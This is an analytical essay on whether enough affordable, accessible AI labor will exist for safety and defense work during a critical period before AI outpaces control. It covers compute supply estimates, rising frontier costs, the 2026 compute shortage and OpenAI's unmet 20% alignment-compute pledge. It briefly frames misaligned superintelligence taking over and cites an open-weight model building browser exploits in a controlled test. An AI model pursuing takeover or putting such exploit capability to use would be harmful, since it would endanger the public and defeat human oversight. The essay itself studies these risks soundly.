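# Scarcity of AI labor for defense during the critical period

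## The assumption that later AI labor will be cheap and available

AI labor is the work that AI models do, such as writing software, searching it for security flaws, and designing and carrying out experiments. Its supply depends on the chips available, how efficiently models use them, and who has permission to use the models. Many people who plan for the arrival of very powerful AI intend to leave much of the work of making AI safe, and of guarding society against its misuse, to AI systems that do not exist yet. They assume that this labor will be cheap and available to whoever needs it.

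Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips. Developers use it to train models, to run experiments and for inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, one of which equals the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, the largest known data center had a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it.

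Defensive work reduces risks from AI or its misuse. Ajeya Cotra, a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), listed many examples on the 80,000 Hours podcast. One is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems honest and steerable. Others are patching flaws in power grids and weapons systems before attackers find them, detecting new pathogens, producing protective equipment quickly, and building tools that help people reason and negotiate. The main competing use of the same labor is capabilities research, which aims to make AI models more capable.

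Cotra's hopes center on "crunch time", the critical period between AI taking over much of AI research and AI becoming too powerful to control or defend against. She thinks it might last about 12 months by default. During that period, AI systems could do a great deal of useful research but could not yet take over the world, and society could redirect their labor from capabilities research to protection. The plan needs the period to last at least six months or so, because nobody would have time to redirect that labor if AI went from manageable to overwhelming in days or weeks.

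### The case for waiting

The case for leaving defensive work to later AI rests partly on how much AI labor is expected to be available. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that AI models' effective cognitive labor is growing more than twentyfold a year. They argue that even if AI improved half as fast, it could overtake all human researchers in its contribution to technological progress. If so, an organization could get far more work from AI in a few years than its human team can produce today.

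Falling costs are another reason to defer some work. Forethought is a nonprofit that studies how to prepare for rapid AI progress. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) advises people who work on threats to humanity's survival to "plan for a world with abundant cognition". It argues that some current work will soon be obsolete, and that people can turn to something else now where it is realistic to wait and have a job done cheaply later. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives as a reason that automation may make today's investments trivially easy to replicate once costs have fallen. Work can also become obsolete when the underlying technology changes. Deep learning replaced earlier generations of translation software, and a defender who builds carefully around today's models may lose that work the same way.

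Abundant AI labor would also let defenders attempt work that nobody has the staff for today. Forethought imagines contact-tracing apps that process detailed information person by person. It also imagines alignment researchers who assess how many possible changes to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would each affect the model's motives, and then choose among them.

AI could turn out to be excellent at coding but poor at biodefense or moral philosophy. Cotra takes this worry seriously, but argues that AI is by definition very good at AI research during the critical period, so people can use it to develop whatever skills the models lack.

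If AI labor will soon be cheap and available, it makes sense for defenders to wait for it. They have few people and limited money, and they give up the best other use of every hour they spend on a task that a machine will soon do for cents.

Forethought also urges defenders to influence how compute is allocated. As AI automates research, progress on any application will depend increasingly on how much compute it is given, so it could be very valuable to win over the company leaders, governments and others who decide this. This advice would have little point if cognition were going to be abundant for everybody. "Abundant" must therefore mean a large total, of which defense could still get only a tiny share.

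### Which problems can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse present a stronger version of the argument for waiting, which they then qualify. It holds that alignment is the only thing worth working on today. If superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, turns out to be catastrophically misaligned, with goals its makers did not intend, it will take over and no other preparation will have mattered. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve the remaining problems.

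MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for many problems. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, paying people to search for drug candidates by hand makes a difference only until then. Nanotechnology and technologies for shaping human preferences will probably come late, so preparing for them now has limited value, although they would still like a few people to build expertise.

The argument fails where the labor would arrive too late. A small group might use AI of middling ability to seize a country, and a later superintelligence under that group's control would not help undo it. Norms on autonomous weapons are forming now, and countries may make major new agreements on outer space by around 2027; the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, however clever the advisers are. Some bargains also make sense only while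 nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's power and resources to a one-in-five chance of everything, but a country that had already won would have no reason to agree to such a deal.

Forethought adds two kinds of work: work that AI will automate slowly because it needs human input or experiments on living things, and work on applications that earn little in the market. Cotra gives the example of stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment, which takes a long time however well AI plans it.

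These exceptions are mostly about time. MacAskill and Moorhouse also say briefly that it is an open question who will have access to superintelligent help. It might be only the heads of the AI companies, or influential people in one country, or nearly everyone. So a problem that seems ideal to postpone, because it arrives late and needs no lead time, can still go unsolved if the people who waited cannot get the AI labor.

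### Four claims that can fail separately

The assumption that later AI labor will be there for defense combines four claims:

1. Enough AI labor will exist during the critical period to do the defensive work.
2. The owners of that labor will give defensive work a substantial share of it.
3. Defenders will have permission to use the models that the work requires.
4. Defenders will be able to afford them.

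AI labor could be scarce even if chips are plentiful, because the supply also depends on efficiency. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold. The labor also has to be of the right kind. Cotra describes an unlucky ordering in which AI becomes superb at AI research months before it is useful for anything else. In that case, AI labor would be abundant throughout the critical period, but a biologist or a diplomat could use almost none of it.

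If the plan fails, Cotra expects it to be because the owners of AI labor give too small a share of it to safety. The published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI a growing role in safety work, but she points out that they do not really commit the companies to using any particular fraction of their AI labor this way, and the companies will face strong competition. Cotra guesses that a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable people might put 100 of them on safety. Such a company could honestly report more safety work than ever while using a thousandth of its labor on it.

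Defenders may not be permitted to use the best models. Under restricted access, a developer or government lets only approved users run a model or use some of its abilities. A developer can also keep its best model in-house. Defenders can fall back on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own chips. But Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity, which is at least half of a 12-month critical period.

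The owner of scarce chips will weigh any sale to a defender against the best alternative use of those chips, which may be training its own next model. Cotra worries that this could price outsiders out, so she proposes that funders prepare to buy AI labor. Optimists can reply that AI gets cheaper every year.

### Cheaper AI and the price of the frontier

A fixed level of AI ability costs less each year, but the strongest model available may still be expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) measured both costs on three benchmarks, covering science questions, competition mathematics and software repair. It multiplied the number of tokens (the small units of text in which developers bill) that each model used to complete the benchmarks by the lowest prices on the market between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly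 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

The two trends are compatible because the models that set records are larger and reason at greater length. Each token gets cheaper, but the best answers use many more tokens. On the science questions, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per run. The software figures are much weaker evidence because they rest on so few models that the data are also consistent with no fall in price.

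Suppose a defender has $30,000 a year for checking code, enough for 30 thorough audits with the best current model at $1,000 each. A year later, tokens cost a tenth as much, so the same audit costs $100. The new best model finds deeper flaws but uses 30 times as many tokens, so its audit costs $3,000. The defender can now buy 300 audits of last year's quality or 10 of this year's. The 300 audits are good value if attackers are also using last year's model, but they may all miss the flaw that matters if attackers have the new one. This example favors the defender because it combines the fastest price fall in the 5-to-10 range (tenfold) with the slowest cost rise in the 3-to-18 range (threefold).

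In 2026, too, the price of a given level of ability fell quickly while the cost of using the most capable models rose. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. Within weeks it had a cheaper model, Claude Opus 5, that did better on a test of professional work at $17.79 a task against $22.30, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. But Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, found that Fable 5.1 at its maximum effort setting cost $3.76 per task on the firm's main index, against $3.14 for Fable 5. Token prices had not changed, but the newer model used about 1.7 times as many output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the company cut token prices by a fifth in November, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Yet CloudZero, a vendor that cites independent testing, reports that the cost per task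 at maximum effort roughly doubled. At OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra costs five times as much per token as GPT-6 Sol, the model below it.

New frontier models are sometimes cheaper than the ones they replace. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announced those models at less than half the token price of their predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview. Defenders can also save a good deal by accepting slightly less than the best performance. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a score of 66 at its maximum effort setting, for $3.76 a task, and 65 at the next setting down, for $2.72.

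The main objection to this worry is that high prices do not last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, says that if the fastest declines continue, a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it will cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that. It adds that even the launch price has to be compared with what people would charge for the same job. The evidence that prices fall rapidly is good, though Epoch is careful about the size of the fall. Its earlier *AI inference price trends* reported declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, but Epoch now considers those figures less than ideal evidence because they leave out the longer outputs of reasoning models. Epoch also warns that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be brittle, and that benchmarks overstate their abilities.

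The objection holds for a defender who can wait two years. In a critical period of 12 months, the same defender sees only one price drop, from $50,000 to $5,000, and it comes as the period ends. Whether the objection holds also depends on the task. The standard for screening DNA orders for known pathogens is more or less fixed, so that work should become cheap. The standard rises with the frontier for tasks such as finding software flaws before an attacker with the newest model does, or checking the work of an AI system stronger than any before it. For those tasks, the relevant price is that of frontier AI labor.

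Prices alone cannot show whether owners will share AI labor or let defenders use it. Seven cases from 2023 to 2026 offer more direct evidence, because each has an identifiable owner of AI labor, competing uses for it, and some account of what defenders got or could expect. The cases include a market shortage, a company's broken pledge, restricted models, a forecast and a funder's plan. Each of the four claims looks weaker in at least one of them.

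## The computing shortage of 2026 and how developers divide their compute

In 2026 the leading AI companies had more customers than they could serve well. Nobody was trying to deprive defenders of AI labor, and defenders who bought it on the open market faced the same prices and limits as everyone else. The shortage therefore gives some idea of how defenders fare when the only obstacle is demand from other buyers. It bears on two of the four claims, namely that enough AI labor will exist and that defenders will be able to afford it.

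### How many tokens the world's chips can produce

In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's newest Nvidia chips could together write between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second. The range is wide because output speed depends heavily on how much text the model has to read first.

The chips were 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, about 40% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. The researchers know little about the design of closed models, so they imagined all of these chips running Kimi K2.6, at the time the most capable open-weight model on their index.

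A chip handles a request in two stages. It first reads all of the input in parallel, which keeps its arithmetic units busy, and saves intermediate results in memory, in what engineers call the KV cache, so that it does not have to process the text again. It then writes the answer one token at a time. The arithmetic units are mostly idle during this stage because the chip has to fetch the model's weights and the saved results from memory for every token.

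Take one rack of 72 GB200s that serves B users at once, each of whom sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. Reading the inputs takes about B milliseconds of calculation, and writing the answers takes about 0.5B more. Moving data has a large fixed cost. Kimi K2.6's weights fill 500 gigabytes and the rack's memory moves 576 terabytes per second, so the rack needs 868 milliseconds to fetch the weights a thousand times, whether it has one user or hundreds. The users' saved results add about 0.5B milliseconds. Since the chips can calculate for one batch of requests while they move data for another, a full cycle takes as long as the slower job:

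cycle time ≈ max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds

The two jobs take the same amount of time at about 870 users. Below that number, an extra user adds little time, because the rack has to fetch the weights anyway. Above it, each extra user slows all the others, and the rack's total output stops rising.

The researchers also allowed for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. In theory, a rack then writes a little over 600,000 tokens per second. But when the researchers fitted their formula to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, a sibling model, they found that chips reached about 65% of their rated calculating speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, which lowered the estimate to 400,000 tokens per second. They applied the same correction to the faster GB300 racks and calculated a total of 20 billion tokens per second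 for all 48,000 racks.

These totals are easier to picture as a workforce of agents. An agent is a running session in which a model works through a task in many steps, as coding assistants do. If each agent writes 50 tokens per second without pausing, dividing the totals by 50 gives the number of agents that could run at once.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | World output, tokens per second | Agents at 50 tokens per second |
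|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 400 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 120 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 million |

The short requests at the top of the table resemble ordinary chatbot use. The lower rows apply to a defender looking for flaws in a large program, because the agent has to keep a lot of code in context. The average coding request has about 25,000 input tokens, and long sessions easily reach several hundred thousand.

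Longer context, meaning more text for the model to process, lowers the number of agents in two ways. The saved results grow with the text, from about a quarter of a gigabyte per user at 8,000 tokens to roughly 4 gigabytes at 128,000, and the chip must fetch all of them for every token the model writes. The model also compares each token with those before it, so the computation needed to read the text grows faster than its length. In the table, 16 times as much input cuts the number of agents to a fortieth.

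A larger model also lowers the number, because it needs more calculation for each token and has more weights to fetch. If the part of the model that is active for each token doubles in size, a rack already calculating at full speed will produce roughly half as many tokens. The researchers guess from prices that Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April. The bottom row would therefore show fewer than 10 million agents if they all ran the best closed models.

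Other simplifications make the estimate too low. The estimate leaves out older chips and other makers' chips, which made up about 60% of world compute. It also treats every request as a single exchange, as if an agent had to reread its whole history at each step, when in practice chips can reuse saved results from earlier steps. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), at the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, released a test of agentic coding in which more than 95% of the context is already in memory. Reuse avoids most of the reading, though the chip still has to store and fetch the saved results.

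### Why the demand figure is weak

Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to run a fixed model at a fixed context length to grow about 3.4-fold a year, as companies install more and better chips. Demand appears to grow about tenfold a year. If both rates were right and lasted, the ratio of demand to supply would roughly triple every year.

The supply rate is based on chip sales and hardware specifications, while the demand rate is based on proxies that combine different quantities. Google has said that its platforms handle 1.2 billion tokens per second, and Exponential View, which analyzes technology, puts the total for all providers at around 5 billion. Both figures have grown about tenfold in a year. They very likely include the tokens that models read as well as those they write. If models read eight tokens for each one they write, Google's platforms write about 130 million tokens per second.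 In the short and medium settings, the modeled chips could have served all the world's traffic with an AI model as large as Kimi K2.6.

Agents inflate token counts because they reread the same text at each step. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens against 1.4 trillion for humans, but were mostly rereading. An agent that takes twice as many steps to finish the same job may use far more than twice the tokens without providing any more labor.

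The totals also mix large models with small ones. A search summary from a small, cheap model counts as much per token as a security audit by the best model available. Many providers changed their prices over the same period, so some of the growth may reflect cheaper tokens rather than higher demand at a given price.

Another problem with comparing tenfold and 3.4-fold growth is that the gap between them does not measure how many customers went without compute. The tenfold figure measures tokens that providers processed, so enough chips must have been available to process them. If capacity for a fixed model grew only 3.4-fold, the rest of the growth must have come from smaller models, more efficient serving, the reuse of saved text, or chips previously used for other work. The researchers suggest that smaller and more efficient models made the growth possible.

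Epoch AI also estimated demand by starting with the heaviest users. Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. The world has perhaps 30 million software engineers, and about 47% of them used AI daily in mid-2025. If all of those daily users matched Apple's or Meta's intensity, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion written tokens per second. This scenario is hypothetical and based on employers who are unusually keen on AI, and Apple's figure is a spending limit rather than a measure of use.

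Still, it suggests that a shortage is most plausible for long-context work. At the longest context, the chips could generate only 500 million tokens per second, well short of 4 billion. Quilici and colleagues reported in August that long, many-step agent work had come to dominate providers' traffic. A shortage of capacity for that work would leave chatbots fast and cheap while a defender waited for an agent that could fit a whole codebase in its context.

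### How sellers rationed AI labor

Prices and limits are better evidence of a shortage than token counts because they show what buyers had to give up. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% from January through May 2026. But in the past, AI chips have given buyers about 30% more computing for their money each year. In May, a defender spending $100,000 on rented chips got only what $77,000 had bought in January.

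Subscribers mostly kept paying the same nominal price, and the shortage reached them as limits on use. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's servers were not keeping up with demand, and that paying customers were running into usage caps and outages. Anthropic reduced what customers could use at peak hours and gave them incentives to work at other times. OpenAI responded by saying that it would double its own limits. So the shortage was uneven, and a defender whose task ran equally well on either company's models could have switched. (Government officials also claimed that Anthropic was short of compute, in the dispute over its restricted model Claude Mythos.)

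Anthropic was cautious because developers often have to order capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, which could bankrupt the company if demand fell short. He signaled that he would rather lose some customers for a while. A developer that thinks this way will tend to have little spare capacity, so defenders cannot count on getting its idle chips cheaply.

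Off-peak discounts help defensive work that can wait, such as scanning old software for flaws. A team responding to an attack has to work when the attack comes, and may face the same peak-hour cap as everyone else.

Developers themselves dealt with the shortage by paying more for compute. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by its competitor xAI. Colossus 1 has the capacity of about 300,000 H100s. Anthropic was to pay up to $15 billion a year, more than twice its total compute spending in 2025. According to Forkast, the terms were about $1.25 billion a month until May 2029.

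Epoch AI thinks that Anthropic may be paying a large premium, and a rough calculation supports this. If the $15 billion bought only Colossus 1 for the year, the price would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour. The true rate must be lower, because the payment also covers part of the second site. But Denain and Wu (2026) used a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for a chip of the same peak speed when they estimated costs for 2024 and 2025 in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

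The deal shows that even a direct competitor will sell compute if the price is high enough. An outside defender who wants a large block of chips at short notice must bid against companies that can commit $15 billion a year to a single provider.

Anthropic's spending rose from around $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to a reported $6 billion in the second. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion. Downing reported that shortages of computer memory were still getting worse in October.

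### What developers use their compute for

Developers divide their chips between research and customers. Research includes the final training run, which produces the model the company releases, and the experiments that come before it. Outsiders often confuse the two. The experiments consist of smaller-scale trials, generating artificial training data, basic research, and training models that are never released.

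Developers use much more of their research compute for experiments than for final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million, or a tenth, on the final training runs of models such as GPT-4.5. They checked the pattern against two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took about 23% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, although each company's research budget was a small fraction of OpenAI's. Experiments' share of the actual calculations is probably somewhat smaller than their share of spending, because failed jobs and idle time between trials make them use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

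Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference for customers in 2025, a split of roughly 60 to 40. The figures are based on press reports about the company's finances. According to one report, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models, and Epoch took this to mean all research compute. Epoch calculated the $2.7 billion by subtracting a 40% gross margin from $4.5 billion in revenue. It calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative and has no separate number for the company's final training runs.

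The share of compute that goes to serving customers seems to grow as a developer's business grows. At OpenAI, research took more than half of all compute in 2024 and about half in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The two Chinese companies, which have far lower sales, still devoted most of their compute spending to research in 2025, with about 79% at MiniMax in the first nine months and 95% at Z.ai in the first six.

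Developers' total compute spending in 2026 is better known than how they divide their compute. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute this year, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic's third-quarter spending comes to almost $40 billion a year. *Anthropic's IPO takes outside money and keeps the vote* (Linford, 2026) reports that the company's October filing to sell shares lists $265.6 billion in fixed computing payments, more than six years of spending at the third-quarter rate. This total doesn't show how Anthropic will use the chips, but the company is reluctant to leave them idle because it owes the money whether or not customers come.

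Research and inference are also becoming harder to tell apart. OpenAI's researchers now run coding agents for much of their work, and each agent is a model producing output, just as it would for a customer. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures this use at the prices outside customers would pay. Growth at that pace multiplies use 64-fold in six months, so it cannot continue for long. Even so, OpenAI is becoming one of the largest users of its own AI labor. The forecast AI 2027 extends this trend to a time when AI does most AI research.

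The figures for OpenAI, Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai separate research from serving customers, and in some cases final training runs from experiments, but none lists safety or separates alignment research from capabilities research. Some work is hard to classify. For example, an experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell. Developers could still publish a number and explain how they counted such work. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether safety's share is rising or falling.

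A developer such as Anthropic could give safety more compute than some companies use for all their research, with little effect on its own plans. Cotra's guess of one worker in a thousand on safety, applied to Anthropic's current compute spending, would come to about $40 million a year. One percent would be about $400 million, while MiniMax spent $141 million in a year on all of its research compute.

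How hard it is to provide that share depends on where it comes from. Final training runs use a small part of the compute budget and are hard to interrupt. Serving customers brings in the revenue that pays for everything else. Experiments use the most research compute, and safety researchers need many of the same things as other experimenters, such as access to unreleased models and many short training runs, so moving compute from capabilities experiments to safety experiments is technically easy. But it would slow progress on the next model, which is what a company in a close race will least want to do.

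Outside defenders get their AI labor as customers, from the compute a developer has set aside for serving the public, and they lose some of that labor whenever the developer moves chips to research. The two uses already compete for chips hour by hour. Axios reported, citing a source familiar with the matter, that Anthropic schedules training around its customers' peak hours to reduce costs.

### Why the shortage may not last

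Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the supply of AI labor grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the supply of chips grew 2.6-fold. The gap arises because agents need fast memory as well as fast arithmetic, and newer chips have improved in ways that a count of calculations misses. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the index behind this result as a way to capture such differences between chips.

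A rate of 4.6 is well above the 3.4 in the May model. If demand grew tenfold a year, supply would still fall behind, but the ratio of demand to supply would grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year instead of 2.9. Because the demand figure is so poor, the more useful finding is that people who infer the supply of AI labor from chip counts will tend to underestimate it. Some of the gain also came from better use of chips, which does not require new power plants.

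The computing power that chipmakers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Bogaart and colleagues note some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. But according to Epoch AI, the computing power shipped by Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, doubled in a single quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

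If this continues, the shortage could turn into a glut. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI chips manufacturers could build with the high-bandwidth memory expected to ship from 2025 through 2027, since memory is the component that limits chip production, and multiplies that by the number of agents each chip can run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the result as 33 million to 171 million agents running at once, all using frontier models. Because agents can work around the clock, they could work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

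Li and Bye doubt that anyone will pay for all the new compute at today's prices. If developers used only a fifth of it to serve paying customers, that fifth would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. But if the leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows even faster than it has, prices should fall or chips should sit idle, and either would help defenders. Delays in building data centers could postpone this, because chips don't add to the supply of compute until there is a data center to run them in.

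This is the best argument for waiting, but its weak point is the other four-fifths of the compute. During the critical period, a developer that can improve its models by running more AI researchers has a use for every spare chip, even without new customers. The monthly doubling at OpenAI suggests how quickly such internal demand can grow. There will be a glut of AI labor on the market only if the owners of spare compute would rather sell it than use it themselves.

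However, the leading developers do not control most of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates how much compute five American developers, probably the best supplied in the world, were using at the end of 2025. The last column shows each figure as a share of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents of AI compute then in operation worldwide, assuming chips take three months to install.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of operating compute |
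|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the total. If chips take six months to install, only about 12 million were running, and their share rises to about half. The individual estimates are rough because developers rarely disclose which chips they have. For its *AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI infers their computing power from electricity capacity, spending and similar clues. It is least sure about Google DeepMind and Meta, whose parent companies each divide one pool of chips among AI research, advertising and, in Google's case, cloud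 customers.

The leading developers did not control a large part of the world's compute, perhaps more than half. Nearly all of this compute was in use, running social media recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, image and video generators, and tools for biology and robotics. But much of it belongs to cloud companies that rent to anyone who pays, and a government or a rich foundation could outbid an advertiser for some of it more easily than it could persuade OpenAI to postpone a training run.

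This reserve may shrink. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of operating compute at the end of 2025, and both were growing faster than the industry. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, two companies that start with 20% and grow a third faster than the world total each year double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry builds. For them to keep quadrupling their compute each year, the industry would have to more than double its annual spending on chips and data centers, which is already approaching $1 trillion. If a critical period began then, the leading developers would already hold most of the world's existing chips and would be short of new ones.

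Defenders who rent chips from a cloud company can run open-weight models on them, but they cannot run the leading developers' best models, such as Claude or GPT, without the developer's consent. Open-weight models can still do serious security work. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received. Anyone who can rent the chips can run the same model, so compute outside the leading developers' control is as available to attackers as to defenders.

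## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute for alignment research

Developers' published spending figures do not show how much compute goes to safety, but in July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence. This promise is a test of whether the owners of AI labor will give a substantial share of it to defensive work. The conditions were favorable because the researchers worked inside the company, they could use its unreleased models, and one of their two leaders had co-founded it.

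### An early plan to rely on AI labor

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intent. It planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, and then run it on vast amounts of compute to work out how to align stronger systems.

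Leike explained the appeal of this plan to Daniel Filan (2023) in episode 24 of the podcast AXRP. Hiring people is slow, but a company with a working AI researcher can add more by buying chips. If AI did 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, the human team would in effect produce 100 or 1,000 times as much research. Leike also expected automation to help alignment more than capabilities research, because alignment had far fewer people to begin with. That argument holds only if alignment's share of the AI labor is much larger than its share of the staff. If a company divided its chips in proportion to the size of its teams, the balance between the two fields would not change.

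The team also had uses for compute before there was an AI that could do research. It wanted AI assistants to help people judge work that was too hard for them to check alone. It had also already used GPT-4 to write explanations of what individual neurons do in GPT-2, a much older model. Doing this for every neuron in a large model takes a lot of compute.

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for superintelligence alignment. It called a new team its main bet in basic research, but said it expected many teams to contribute.

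A few weeks later, Leike gave more detail to Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said the 20% was a share of all the compute OpenAI had access to at the time or had ordered. It was for work on alignment, "not necessarily for this particular team", and another team that was good at scaling up methods might end up using much of it. A skeptical listener had asked whether the promise would look small as OpenAI bought more chips. Leike replied that the right comparison was with what OpenAI had put into alignment before, and that the increase was a lot more than threefold. He was also pretty confident that OpenAI would provide still more compute if there were a good plan for using it.

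### The team's requests for chips

Leike's confidence proved misplaced. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work all told Fortune that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and the Superalignment team's regular allocation was far smaller than the team had expected. Between reviews, researchers could request extra chips for new projects, which OpenAI called "flex" compute. According to the sources, senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals to the team, and other executives, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn.

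The team kept asking for chips, which suggests that it had work to run on them. It published research in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, and one of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. It is less clear whether the team could have used a full fifth of OpenAI's compute, since it had only about 25 people by the end and Leike had told Wiblin that no existing alignment method was ready to run at scale.

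The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman returned within days after the staff rebelled, but Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said that the team had been short of compute from the start. If the five are right, the promise depended on Sutskever's standing in the company. But if the shortage was there from the start, even a co-founder could not get the company to keep its promise.

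In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI within days of each other and the company disbanded their team, less than a year into its four-year project. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

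Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and some may have resented how OpenAI had treated the team. They did not say what fraction of the company's compute the team received. Still, they agreed on the main point, Leike complained about compute under his own name, and OpenAI did not give a figure in response.

### What OpenAI later said it had promised

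OpenAI did not concede that it had broken the promise. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), the company said it was redistributing the team's work. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company needed rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theories about how to make future ones safe. In a safety update published the same day as Kahn's story, OpenAI (2024) wrote that its safety work had "always happened across OpenAI".

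In July 2024, Brian Schatz and four other senators asked Altman in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2024) whether OpenAI planned to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research and what steps it was taking to do so. They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years. In a post reproduced by NDTV, Altman then said the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

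OpenAI had a point that the compute was not promised to the team alone. Its announcement had said that many teams would contribute, and Leike had said the same publicly when he had good reason to claim the compute for his own team.

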